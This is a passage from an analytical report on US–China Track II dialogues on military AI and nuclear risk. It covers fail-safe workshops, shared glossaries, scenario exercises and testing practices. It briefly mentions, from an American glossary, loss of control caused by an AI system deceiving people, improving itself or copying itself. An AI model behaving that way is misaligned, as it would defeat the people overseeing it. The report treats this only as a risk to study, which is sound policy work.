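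But CISS, a university centre, chose the Chinese team for the Brookings dialogue, and the department's role cannot explain why most of the people it chose were generalists or technology specialists. CACDA's own paper is also more than three years older than the earliest document on the department's AI page, which dates from November 2022. The department may have been working on AI before then, but CACDA may also have taken an interest in AI without being told to. The department's role explains who speaks for China officially better than it explains who joined the Brookings dialogue, where CISS's choices and the interests of individual scholars probably mattered more.

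### CACDA and NTI on nuclear security

CACDA's main American partner in recent years has been the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Since 2018 the two organisations have several times held a Track II dialogue on nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear materials and facilities from theft, sabotage and attack. This is a separate subject from the size and use of the two countries' arsenals, which had caused most of the trouble in the Track 1.5 series.

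The dialogue met again on 28 and 29 July 2026, with China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center as the third organiser. According to NTI, AI was one of three themes, along with the security of new kinds of reactor and the international rules on nuclear security. The meeting took place on the edge of Beijing, at a training centre that the US and Chinese governments had built together. Presidents Obama and Hu agreed to the project in January 2011, and the centre opened in 2016. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, doubts that the two governments could easily collaborate on such a project today.

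Thorpe gives the fullest account of what the participants said about AI. They thought it could help guards rehearse more realistic threats and help operators keep track of nuclear material, especially in transit. They also worried about cyber attacks that use AI, about staff who come to depend on the software too much, and about security failures caused by machine error. They agreed on three recommendations:

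- people should stay involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI
- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) should have the money and authority to govern the use of AI in nuclear security
- countries with growing nuclear capabilities should make training in AI safety a priority

The first recommendation resembles the human-control pledge but applies to facility security, not weapons use. The second is more specific than most of what the Brookings teams have published, because it names an institution and a job for it. Agreement was probably easier because both countries run many civilian reactors and neither wants anyone to steal nuclear material. However, Thorpe works for one of the organisers and argues in his article for continuing the dialogue, so he may have left out disagreements.

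### The fail-safe workshops

NTI has also held three workshops in Beijing on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear-armed state examines its own nuclear weapons, procedures and command systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried out such reviews in 1990–92 and 2022–24.

The Beijing think tank Grandview Institution, not CACDA, hosted these workshops, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based group of former leaders and experts, helped organise them. Grandview has become a regular partner in such talks. In December 2025 it and the British mediation group Inter Mediate ran another US–China dialogue, on nuclear deterrence and the effects of AI on nuclear security, according to the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF, 2025).

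CFISS, CACDA's partner in the Track 1.5 series, did not host the fail-safe workshops, the nuclear security dialogue or the Brookings dialogue. It has not necessarily closed or given up dialogue, and it keeps a personal link to CISS through Zhang Tuosheng.

The first workshop took place on 11–13 October 2024. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records that "fail-safe" has no easy equivalent in Chinese. The participants compared four possible definitions, including one about preventing a loss of control over nuclear weapons and another about managing the consequences of an accident. They thought a definition in military language would work better than an academic one because political and military leaders would understand it more easily.

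Participants at this workshop saw AI as one of several reasons for urgency. They agreed that AI, cyber threats and the modernisation of nuclear forces could together leave leaders even less time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they wanted reviews to look for ways to give them more. They also discussed no-first-use policies and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch.

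Fail-safe reviews avoid several of the old objections to nuclear talks. A government can conduct one without negotiating a treaty, admitting inspectors or telling anyone the results. China would therefore not have to disclose anything about its smaller arsenal, a step its experts had always resisted. But other countries cannot tell whether a review has made anything safer, or even whether it has taken place.

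Sam Nunn, a former senator, and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, led a more prominent American delegation to the second workshop, in October 2025. NTI also lists James Ellis, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces, as a member. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* says the group suggested new topics for its meetings, including the possibility that weaknesses in AI, cyber or space-based systems could lead to the unauthorised or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. The organisers planned to keep promoting a review in China, to raise the talks to Track 1.5 and to meet again around October 2026. The Americans were also invited to an arms control forum that China's defence ministry was to host in Changsha.

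The third workshop took place on 9–10 November 2026. NTI reports that its president, Christine Wormuth, led the American team. The participants worked on principles for reviews and compared their views on how AI might add to nuclear risks and how fail-safe practices could adapt. AI had a larger part in the talks than in 2024. NTI describes the Chinese participants as experts and former officials. Its summaries of the first two meetings also mentioned current officials, so the planned move to Track 1.5 does not appear to have happened.

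Ten days later, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps for managing those risks. It does not indicate that the workshop influenced the announcement. Earlier in 2026, American and Chinese officials had talked quietly about American allegations of Chinese nuclear testing.

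### People with ties to both fields

Some of the Chinese participants in these nuclear meetings also belong to the AI dialogue. CISS named Wu Riqiang as a member of its AI team in 2024, and he attended the fail-safe workshop in 2025, according to APLN (2025). His attendance shows that he has taken part in nuclear dialogue as well as written about nuclear strategy. Two days after the workshop, he and Li Bin met the NTI and APLN delegations at CISS.

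AsiaOne reports that Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, took part in the Brookings dialogue. The biography with Jiang's 2025 essay lists Jiang as a member of CACDA and of a network for young professionals from the five recognised nuclear powers, and as a participant in several Track II dialogues on US–China strategic stability. Wu and Jiang bring the number of people known to have joined both the Brookings dialogue and nuclear talks from three to five. All five are Chinese, and they are still a small minority of the known participants.

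Liu Chong, one of the original three, is also a member of CACDA. Their membership does not show that the association sent him or Jiang to the nuclear or AI talks.

Li Chijiang was secretary-general of CACDA when he joined the second Brookings round in 2020. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists a Li Chijiang as deputy director general of its arms control department. That official led the Chinese delegation to the A Coruña summit. The two are very probably the same person, although neither the ministry's list nor the summit report describes the official's earlier career. If so, a participant in the unofficial AI talks later represented China on military AI.

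Dai Huaicheng is now secretary-general of CACDA. Dai gave an opening speech at the July 2026 nuclear security dialogue, sits on UNIDIR's board of trustees and met its director during the AI visit to Beijing. These institutional links do not mean that Dai took part in the Brookings dialogue.

Jiang's proposals show most clearly how someone with this background applies nuclear ideas to AI. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025) wants the two countries to consider promising not to attack the AI systems in each other's NC3, including by corrupting their data, and to explore a ban on unmanned vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, starting with the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Jiang also recommends fail-safe reviews in case keeping humans in charge is not enough. The essay reports that some Chinese experts now apply the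 old argument for a no-first-use policy to AI. They think such a policy would reduce the danger from AI by simplifying NC3 and relieving the pressure to act quickly.

Jiang admits that such proposals may not influence policy. An earlier Track II dialogue had warned about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems, but Jiang writes that its points did not appear in anything the two governments agreed on. In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings published further proposals, including a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Jiang wanted the definition because the two countries might otherwise use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

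None of the Americans whom NTI names at its fail-safe workshops is a known member of the Brookings dialogue. But the November 2026 delegation included Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, so by then an American from an AI institute was taking part in a nuclear dialogue.

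## Working methods taken from nuclear talks

Two sides can use the same words and mean different things, which is why nuclear experts spent years on "deterrence" and why Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control." Experts in both fields wrote glossaries for this reason. The AI talks also use scenario exercises, voluntary codes and private briefings for officials. Much of this resembles the nuclear talks, but that does not prove that anyone copied it, because soldiers played war games and diplomats briefed their ministries long before either set of talks began. The glossary is the only one of these methods for which a participant has named a nuclear model.

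### Glossaries

The nuclear experts spent years on definitions because, according to Santoro, they thought it pointless to discuss the issues without a common language. The American and Chinese scientists' groups met for years to compile their bilingual nuclear security glossary, published in Washington and Beijing in 2008. Later, led by China, the governments of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a glossary of key nuclear terms.

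Santoro thinks the work on definitions improved the unofficial talks considerably, but within limits. The experts went on disagreeing about some important terms and never defined others. In 2022 "strategic stability" still had no definition in any official document, even in the United States.

The evidence that AI experts borrowed the idea of a shared glossary comes from Xiao Qian of CISS. In the 2025 Brookings webinar, she said the AI dialogue had kept going through bad years partly because it had a precedent. The five powers had published their nuclear glossary in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. If they could agree on such sensitive terms, she saw no reason for China and the United States not to try the same for AI.

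The working method carried over, as Xiao openly acknowledged, but the precedent she cited was an official project of five governments. She did not mention the 2008 glossary or the years that the Track 1.5 series spent on vocabulary. Nuclear veterans do not seem to have brought the method with them either. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists a working group of 14 people, none of whom is among the Chinese experts known to have joined nuclear talks. The teams might well have written a glossary without any precedent, since Kahl said in the webinar that they realised early on that they could not understand each other precisely without shared definitions.

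The teams produced two separate glossaries, although Xiao spoke of a joint one. The Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, published on 30 August 2024, contains the American experts' definitions. The Chinese experts published their own, also in English, under largely the same headings.

Their entries for "meaningful human control" show how far apart two definitions can be. The American team gives the phrase three parts:

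- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the action is lawful
- designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, well enough to keep it under effective control

The American team took this wording from a paper by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Its glossary separately quotes the Pentagon's rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

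The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is a term coined by scholars, not an official military one. The team takes it to mean that a person gives confirmation at critical points in a mission, such as when the system verifies a target and again before it strikes. The weapon must not rely only on its sensors or software.

As written, the two definitions would classify some weapons differently. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone to destroy radars in an area without civilians, and the drone selects its targets without further approval. The commander may have exercised meaningful human control under the American definition by making an informed decision at launch, but nobody has under the Chinese one, because nobody confirmed the targets. A poorly trained operator who approves every target the software suggests could satisfy the Chinese definition, which does not mention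 the operator's training or knowledge, but would fail the American one.

The two sides had good reasons to leave such differences in place, since a compromise would have hidden why they existed. The American team says the parallel glossaries are meant to let each side know exactly what the other means. Hass said in the webinar that the participants were not looking for the lowest common denominator. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, explained that when its members discussed meaningful human control, they were also trying to learn why they defined it differently.

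The experts also had no authority to settle the terms. Where they could, both teams drew on their own governments' texts, including Pentagon directives for the Americans and the Chinese military's dictionary and national standards for the Chinese. The American team adds that none of its definitions is official and that government policy will override them. A blend of the two teams' definitions would have matched neither government's usage, so it would have done little to help readers understand a statement from Beijing or Washington.

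For some terms, a shared definition would also have meant taking a position in treaty talks. The two Track II teams could hardly agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon without one of them abandoning its government's position. The American team uses the Pentagon's definition: a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Chinese team quotes China's 2022 paper for the UN talks on such weapons, which proposes banning "unacceptable" ones and regulating the rest. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, needs no human at any stage, cannot be stopped once activated, kills regardless of circumstances and learns in ways that people cannot predict. A weapon apparently must have all five features to count as unacceptable, so one with an off switch would not be banned.

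The teams have kept adding terms. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that each side defined nine of the 20 risk terms they had exchanged in Munich. Brookings added nine terms to the American glossary in March 2025 and a tenth in January 2026. Like the glossary method itself, one of these additions, "strategic stability", came from the nuclear talks, where experts never agreed on its meaning. The American team defines it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This covers all military force, not just nuclear weapons, but is still far narrower than the Chinese use of the phrase for the whole relationship.

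Meserole recalled that before the AI teams began the glossaries, each side circulated memos ahead of the early rounds. He thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If each military believes that the other does not understand these failures, it may expect its rival to field unsafe systems and may cut corners itself to keep up. The memos weakened this reason for cutting corners by showing each team that the other knew the dangers, but it is unclear whether either military heard about them.

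### Scenario exercises

In the nuclear series, using invented countries let participants discuss how a crisis might escalate, which the Chinese side had at first refused to do. Santoro adds that the participants rarely tried to solve problems together, and did so only during tabletop exercises.

A similar exercise took place in a US–China series on military AI, separate from the Brookings dialogue, that met in Thailand in May 2024. A former senior American official described the exercise anonymously in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, published by the American defence technology news site DefenseScoop. The organisers gave the two countries names such as Greenland and Blueland. In the scenario, a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit the other's aircraft unintentionally, killing the pilot.

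The participants soon saw that, with relations between the United States and China so tense, nobody would believe that explanation. The country that fired could not prove it was telling the truth unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on letting others see how it had prepared the weapon. According to the official, this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had wanted to agree on broad principles and now accepted that they would have to discuss details. That is an American's view of what the Chinese participants learned, but the reasoning applies to either country, since a government that has promised to keep humans in charge would still have to explain the pilot's death.

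Schneider told the Brookings webinar that the first exercises she designed for that dialogue were simple hypothetical cases, meant to get people away from their scripts. One was on AI and nuclear use, although she had wondered whether the teams were ready for it. Later, at in-person meetings, mixed teams of Americans and Chinese worked through an accident with an AI weapon in a conventional war. She writes the scenarios so that nobody can tell which country is which. The two sides have also taken turns proposing scenarios, and she finds that their choices show what each side fears most.

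No one in these accounts cites the nuclear exercises as a model, and Schneider, who runs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, would have known how to design such games without them. The sources therefore show only a resemblance. The nuclear exercises were about what leaders would do in a crisis. The case of the dead pilot differs in an important way, because it also depends on why the machine fired, and the two countries have no agreed way to establish that.

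The exercises have won some outside praise. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, simulations are especially valuable, and the most productive talks will probably be unofficial ones about practice. The commentary also argues that the two governments are unlikely to negotiate an AI treaty soon and that a hotline for AI incidents would probably not be worth much.

Talking about practice did not always bring the two sides closer. During a discussion of acceptable error rates in the Thailand series, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable. He asked in reply what the toll would be: "One dead American?" The American who told the story thought the official might have been joking, but said the exchange was "pretty contentious".

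### Voluntary codes and the Thailand meeting

The nuclear talks offer little precedent for writing codes. The rules of the scientists' exchange excluded joint statements, and Santoro writes that the later dialogues put forward few solutions. He would like to see more joint studies like the 2012 volume on the long-term strategic relationship, which Pacific Forum, the American contractor SAIC and CACDA published together, but such a study is still far from a set of rules.

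Experts in the AI talks have drafted rules at least twice. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva, brought together Chinese, American and other experts for two years to draft a code for military systems that use AI. According to the *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, the experts wanted to see whether they could agree on principles and limits, especially for the countries with the most advanced technology. The experts were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law.

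Some of them had taken part in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where governments repeat their public positions. The Centre hoped that a discreet process would achieve more before the weapons became too common to limit. There may be little time left. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that militaries have already used drones and targeting systems with significant autonomy in recent conflicts.

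According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agreed that "considering restrictions" like those in the draft could make the systems safer and accidental use and escalation less likely. They did not say that their governments should adopt the restrictions.

The second document deals with testing. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished that December after nearly two years of work. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper contains 22 practices, including these:

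- militaries should test a system in conditions as close as possible to those in which they will use it
- they should keep testing it for as long as it is in service
- they should look for errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command and control
- they should take particular care with large language models, whose weaknesses could carry over into military systems
- lawyers should be able to check from the tests whether a weapon complies with the laws of war
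- governments should consider common standards for investigating serious accidents
- states should publish some of their testing methods

The last item is the most surprising, because Chinese delegates to the nuclear talks had argued for years that the weaker side needs secrecy. The item may have been easier to accept because it concerns testing methods rather than the number or location of weapons. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), a longer version of the same 22 practices, suggests specific documents for states to publish, but only where national security allows, which is a large exception. The experts left governments to decide whether any of the practices should become binding.

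The Thailand meeting was a step towards these practices. It took place at about the same time as the first official US–China talks on AI, which were held in Geneva. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that when he joined the series around 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code for autonomous weapons. The Americans took a while to understand that the Chinese meant something different by "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Even "system" caused trouble, because the Chinese equivalent might be translated back as "platform". He said the two sides grasped the differences only when they put their definitions on paper.

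The group then took up testing, and the Americans went to Thailand intending to finalise a set of standards. DefenseScoop does not name the organisers, but they were very probably CNAS and INHR, a non-profit organisation that convenes experts. The testing practices that CNAS published seven months later almost certainly came from this group. They match its work in subject and timing, and they also match a proposal for investigating accidents that the anonymous official described. CNAS refers readers to INHR for the full paper. The two organisations run a dialogue among American, Chinese and international experts, and a working group from that dialogue met in Thailand and the United States in May 2024 to discuss AI and biology. The group in the DefenseScoop report had chosen AI and chemical and biological weapons as its next subject.

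The origin of the code of conduct is less certain. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue convened the experts who wrote it, but Shanahan's description of the group's earlier work fits the code well. CNAS and the Centre also describe their participants and aims in very similar language. The most likely explanation is that many of the same experts worked first on the code with the Centre and then on testing with INHR and CNAS. The Centre has since worked on AI with Tsinghua CISS in another format. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes four dialogues between Chinese and European experts that the two organisations held in 2024 and 2025.

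Nothing in these sources shows that the drafters took the idea of a code from nuclear talks. The only earlier forum the Centre mentions is the UN process on autonomous weapons. However, INHR supports Track II talks on AI and nuclear risk among the five recognised nuclear powers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its founding president, Eric Richardson, leads its mediation work on AI. ICAS's *Eric Richardson* describes him as a lawyer and former diplomat who worked on China and North Korea and headed the American team at the UN Human Rights Council. Shanahan came to the talks from military AI. DefenseScoop reports that the series already existed when an expert suggested AI as a topic in about 2018, so it may have begun with another subject.

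### Briefing officials

Participants in both sets of talks reported privately to their governments but kept quiet in public. In the Track 1.5 nuclear series, the organisers met with American officials before and after each round. Santoro recalls that after Presidents Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, several Chinese experts said they would recommend official nuclear talks to their government.

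The Americans who went to Thailand followed much the same routine. Before the trip they met Pentagon officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and they planned to go over the results with them afterward. They also asked DefenseScoop not to publish until the meeting was over, to "protect the process". The former official said that retired officials also "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues. The Americans could only hope that the Chinese participants did the same.

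The Americans also assumed that someone on the Chinese side attended each meeting to gather information about them. The former official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster.

A participant in the Thailand meeting thought that AI would probably not have been one of the seven results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 without Track II talks, because officials needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant had an interest in saying so and offered no evidence that a particular briefing had changed an official's advice.

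Briefing officials is so common in unofficial diplomacy that the similarity is weak evidence the AI experts learned it from nuclear talks. The practice continues in talks that cover both AI and nuclear weapons. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* describes a series on AI in nuclear command systems with participants from the five nuclear powers. The series included four in-person roundtables and separate consultations with those countries' disarmament ambassadors.

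The briefings may matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because officials have more use for a briefing on a subject when they have not yet taken a position on it. By 2004, when the Track 1.5 series began, China had held its no-first-use position for 40 years, and an expert who came home with a new argument was unlikely to change it. The Brookings Institution's *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) points out that the AI dialogue has been able to explore subjects before the governments had fully developed their positions.

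### Testing software that changes after release

The testing practices deal with a problem that the nuclear talks never had to solve. Developers update AI software often, so the version that soldiers use in June may differ from the one that testers approved in March. In a guidebook on testing such systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid changes make it hard to generalise from any one test. In a description of its work on AI, the department's office responsible for this kind of testing goes further and calls comprehensive testing and fixed configurations unrealistic.

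Arms control agreements have mostly dealt with missiles, launchers and warheads, which inspectors can count and which change little between visits. In the US–China nuclear talks, the experts argued about how many weapons China needed and when it might use them, and did not have to ask whether a warhead would still behave as it had in its last test. For an AI weapon, that may be the main question, and inspectors could not answer it by counting weapons.

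The 22 practices therefore treat testing as ongoing. A military should retest a system after an update, though perhaps less thoroughly than the first time, and before using it in a different environment. Its plans should set out how it will update software already in the field, including what the units using it may do. The experts worried most about systems that keep learning while in use. These can improve with experience, but they can also end up in untested states, and they give attackers more opportunities to interfere.

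China's 2022 paper lists learning beyond what people can predict as one of the five features of an unacceptable weapon, so Chinese experts may be able to support strict testing of systems that learn this way without departing from their government's official position.

The American glossary also covers "loss of control", and lists among its causes an AI system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. Participants in the fail-safe workshops in Beijing also discussed losing control of nuclear weapons, but that danger comes from accidents, mistakes and people acting without authority.

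Neither country is likely to let the other's government lead an inquiry into an accident involving its forces' AI weapons. The former official in the DefenseScoop article said that China would probably not admit the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The group was therefore trying to develop its own standards for such investigations. Each country would need some other reason to trust that its rival had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until the problem was fixed.

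The longer version of the practices leaves open four questions that governments would have to settle first: which accidents are serious enough to investigate, whether anyone from outside the country could take part, how to protect secret information about the weapon, and how much to publish.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks on AI incidents. They draw on a maritime model rather than a nuclear one, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They infer from the precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

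## The view that continuity helps

David Edelman and Ryan Hass, members of the Brookings dialogue, gave a full defence of unofficial (Track II) talks in a Brookings podcast from Geneva in July 2026. Hass said he had met scepticism about Track II in government and since leaving it, and asked Edelman how he answered people who doubted that outsiders could achieve anything.

Edelman acknowledged that Track II participants are not the government, but he regards this as an advantage. They can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials do not have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to work out possible directions. Edelman hoped that Track II produced better ideas than official talks, though he did not claim that it had more access. He thinks Washington and Beijing keep talking,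 whether or not they trust each other, because both have an interest in avoiding an unintended war, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

Hass added that progress is "very jagged". Several meetings may seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot, so a group that quits after a few bad rounds may miss the productive one. This is hard to test because a dialogue that is about to improve looks much like one that is failing.

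Others make similar arguments. Xiao Qian told the 2025 Brookings webinar that even if governments were not ready to discuss military AI directly, scholars should go ahead and "get ready for the future". Jack Shanahan, the retired general in the Thailand series, told DefenseScoop that he can be cynical about such meetings too, but thinks AI is important enough that people should try.

None of them argues that nuclear veterans should run AI talks, and neither Edelman nor Hass is known to be one. The case for continuity with the nuclear talks combines their points about long-running dialogues with what participants learned in the nuclear ones. It has four premises: an experienced group saves time, it keeps meeting when official talks stop, its former officials can carry ideas to governments, and discussing AI in NC3 requires nuclear expertise.

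Most of the evidence comes from participants, who know what happened in the meetings but also have reason to defend their dialogue and, in some cases, to satisfy donors. Meeting dates and membership lists are therefore better evidence than participants' opinions of their own success.

### Saving time

Santoro writes that the nuclear experts took several years to build trust, or rather "rules of engagement", before they could discuss the issues substantively. If so, a dialogue that starts over with strangers would have to repeat that process. With veterans, the same people and working methods carry over, and the participants already know how to disagree without ending the conversation.

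Chris Meserole said at the webinar that keeping the early rounds private took some pressure off the discussions. The teams also made time for dinners and side conversations, and he thought the friendships formed there helped a great deal once the pandemic forced them to meet online.

But Meserole also said the teams developed these methods by trial and error. Few of their known members had been in nuclear talks, yet they published a short list of shared positions 14 months after first meeting. The nuclear experts had spent most of their first four or five years defining terms. The comparison is a little unfair, since the AI teams' points were very general and a nuclear veteran, Li Bin, led the Chinese side in two of the first three rounds. Still, it suggests a mostly new group can learn to work together fairly quickly.

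The history of the AI glossaries gives the premise more support. The nuclear experts turned to definitions after their first few rounds, but according to CISS, the AI teams did not set up a terminology working group until their seventh. The AI teams published their main glossaries in August 2024, nearly five years after the first round. Nuclear veterans might have persuaded them to start sooner, but the teams might then have spent all five years on definitions.

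The Brookings dialogue now has experience of its own. Dong Ting joined in 2023 and went straight to work on terminology, so a newcomer can benefit from the existing team's experience. This is a good reason to keep the dialogue going, but a much weaker reason to recruit people from the nuclear talks.

### Meeting when official talks stop

Xiao and Zhu argue that when official communication breaks down, experts can keep a channel open and continue to inform policymakers. This claim is about the continuity of organisations and can be tested against meeting dates.

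Official talks broke down twice while the AI dialogue was running. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing responded with missiles, warships and warplanes, as TRENDS Research's *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait* (2022) describes. It also broke off several official channels, including military and climate talks. ICAS (2023) reported that climate talks in July 2023 were the first major ones in over a year. Gupta (2023), in *US-China Relations*, found that defence exchanges were still lagging that September.

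The second break came in July 2024, when China put off official nuclear talks. The two governments had held official talks on AI once, that May. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) counted more than two years without another official conversation on AI.

CISS (2022) gives the dates of the first six AI rounds, which took place between October 2019 and April 2022. The table compares the timing of the sixth and later rounds with that of the official breaks.

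| AI round | Date | Official talks at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Four months before the first break |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Before or after the first break |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Climate talks under way again, defence exchanges still lagging |
| 9 | February 2024 | Presidents had agreed to official AI talks, which had not yet met |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | A month after the official AI meeting |
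| 11 | 7 October 2024 | About three months after China put off nuclear talks |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | No second official AI meeting |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | No second official AI meeting |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Three months before the presidents agreed to resume AI talks |

The result for the first break is unclear. CISS counted seven rounds by the time the terminology group first met on 10 August, almost certainly in 2023, so the seventh round could have taken place before Pelosi's visit or up to a year after it. Either way, the teams held only one round in the nearly 18 months between the sixth and the eighth, compared with about two at their earlier pace. The pandemic cannot fully explain the slowdown, since they had already held four rounds online. Still, the dialogue did not stop, and the teams held the eighth round before military contacts had recovered.

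The second break hardly affected the schedule. The teams met in Bali the month before it and in Venice about three months after. They held five rounds between the official AI meeting of May 2024 and the presidents' agreement of May 2026. The longest gap was the nine months before the Dubai round, which CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes. However, the second break was an easier test than the first, because China had suspended only talks about nuclear weapons and the presidents themselves made the human-control pledge in November 2024.

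The Track 1.5 nuclear series is the best counterexample to the premise, because it ended despite 15 years' experience. Santoro recalls that when the series was at its best, arms sales to Taiwan made the atmosphere tense but never prevented useful work. Political tensions did impede the work once the wider relationship worsened and senior Chinese participants stayed away. Nuclear experts then rarely met online during the pandemic, while the much newer AI group held four rounds.

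Dialogues with no nuclear background have also met when relations were tense. The Bush China Foundation (2023) and Peking University held a round of their general policy dialogue on 16 February 2023 to discuss the crisis over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. An older security dialogue, between the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) and CFISS, one of the Chinese partners in the Track 1.5 nuclear series, has also continued and held its 15th annual meeting in October 2025.

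Both old and new groups can survive a diplomatic break, and nuclear experience does not seem to determine which ones do. Funding and whether the Chinese side is willing to attend probably matter more. The Track 1.5 nuclear series lost both, while the AI dialogue kept its donors and its Chinese partner.

Meeting also does not guarantee progress. Xiao said in the webinar that new sanctions made the dialogue harder and that political tension had limited what it achieved. By September 2026 she was warning that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wanted them to be able to attend meetings without fearing that doing so would make future travel or exchanges harder.

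### Carrying ideas to governments

Edelman compared Track II with the United Nations group on cyber security he had served on. Its members tried to anticipate where policy was going and reach a common understanding, and governments could then take up some of their work or reject it. Continuity of people is useful in such groups because former officials know which ideas a government could use and whom to tell about them.

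The weakness of deniable talks is that governments are free to ignore the ideas they produce, as Beijing and Washington both did with advice from the nuclear talks. Deniability also makes success hard to detect, because a government that adopts an idea from an unofficial meeting has little reason to say so.

Kahl, Hass and Edelman all worked in government and can talk to former colleagues. Chinese participants have a more formal route to their government, through the official observers and summary reports that Xiao and Zhu describe. The members named in CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) are mostly academics and researchers, but they include two retired senior colonels from the National Defense University and a department director at a major Beijing think tank.

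Another series of AI talks has had more senior Chinese participants. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) reports on a video meeting in February 2025. Wang Chao, president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. The delegation included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet.

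Chinese experts can therefore probably get a report to the right office at least as reliably as Americans can, but it is much less clear that they can persuade anyone there. Santoro notes that China prefers to settle the main issues at the top and let practical crisis arrangements follow, while the United States prefers to start with working-level agreements. If so, a practical proposal from an expert meeting may have to wait in Beijing until the leaders decide they want something like it.

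Beijing may also find it harder to disown its experts. When state employees take part and officials observe, Americans may treat a personal opinion as a message from the government. In a collection of Chinese expert opinion published around the May 2026 summit, the newsletter aisafetychina cautions that such views are not official policy, though they help shape the domestic debate. One of the experts it quotes, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had called at Davos in January for official AI talks to resume. The presidents agreed to this four months later, but the timing does not show that he influenced them.

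Some critics think China gains more from these exchanges because the Americans disclose more. Santoro accepts that the Americans disclose more, but points out that Washington already publishes much of the same information in its nuclear policy reviews. The meetings let Americans correct Chinese misreadings of those reviews. Because China publishes so little, even a guarded conversation can teach the Americans something, and the same is probably true of military AI.

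### Nuclear expertise and NC3

In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS argues that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and that both countries should also consider the possible benefits. They would therefore have to agree on red lines within the systems, which is why the talks need so much detail. Sun suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, from deployment to decision, and identifying the risks at each one.

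In the same report, Qi Haotian argues that the danger extends well beyond the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Militaries are adding AI at many points in large systems of people and machines. AI may also help a stronger country find a weaker one's nuclear forces. If the weaker country then doubted that its missiles would survive an attack, it might feel pressure to fire them first.

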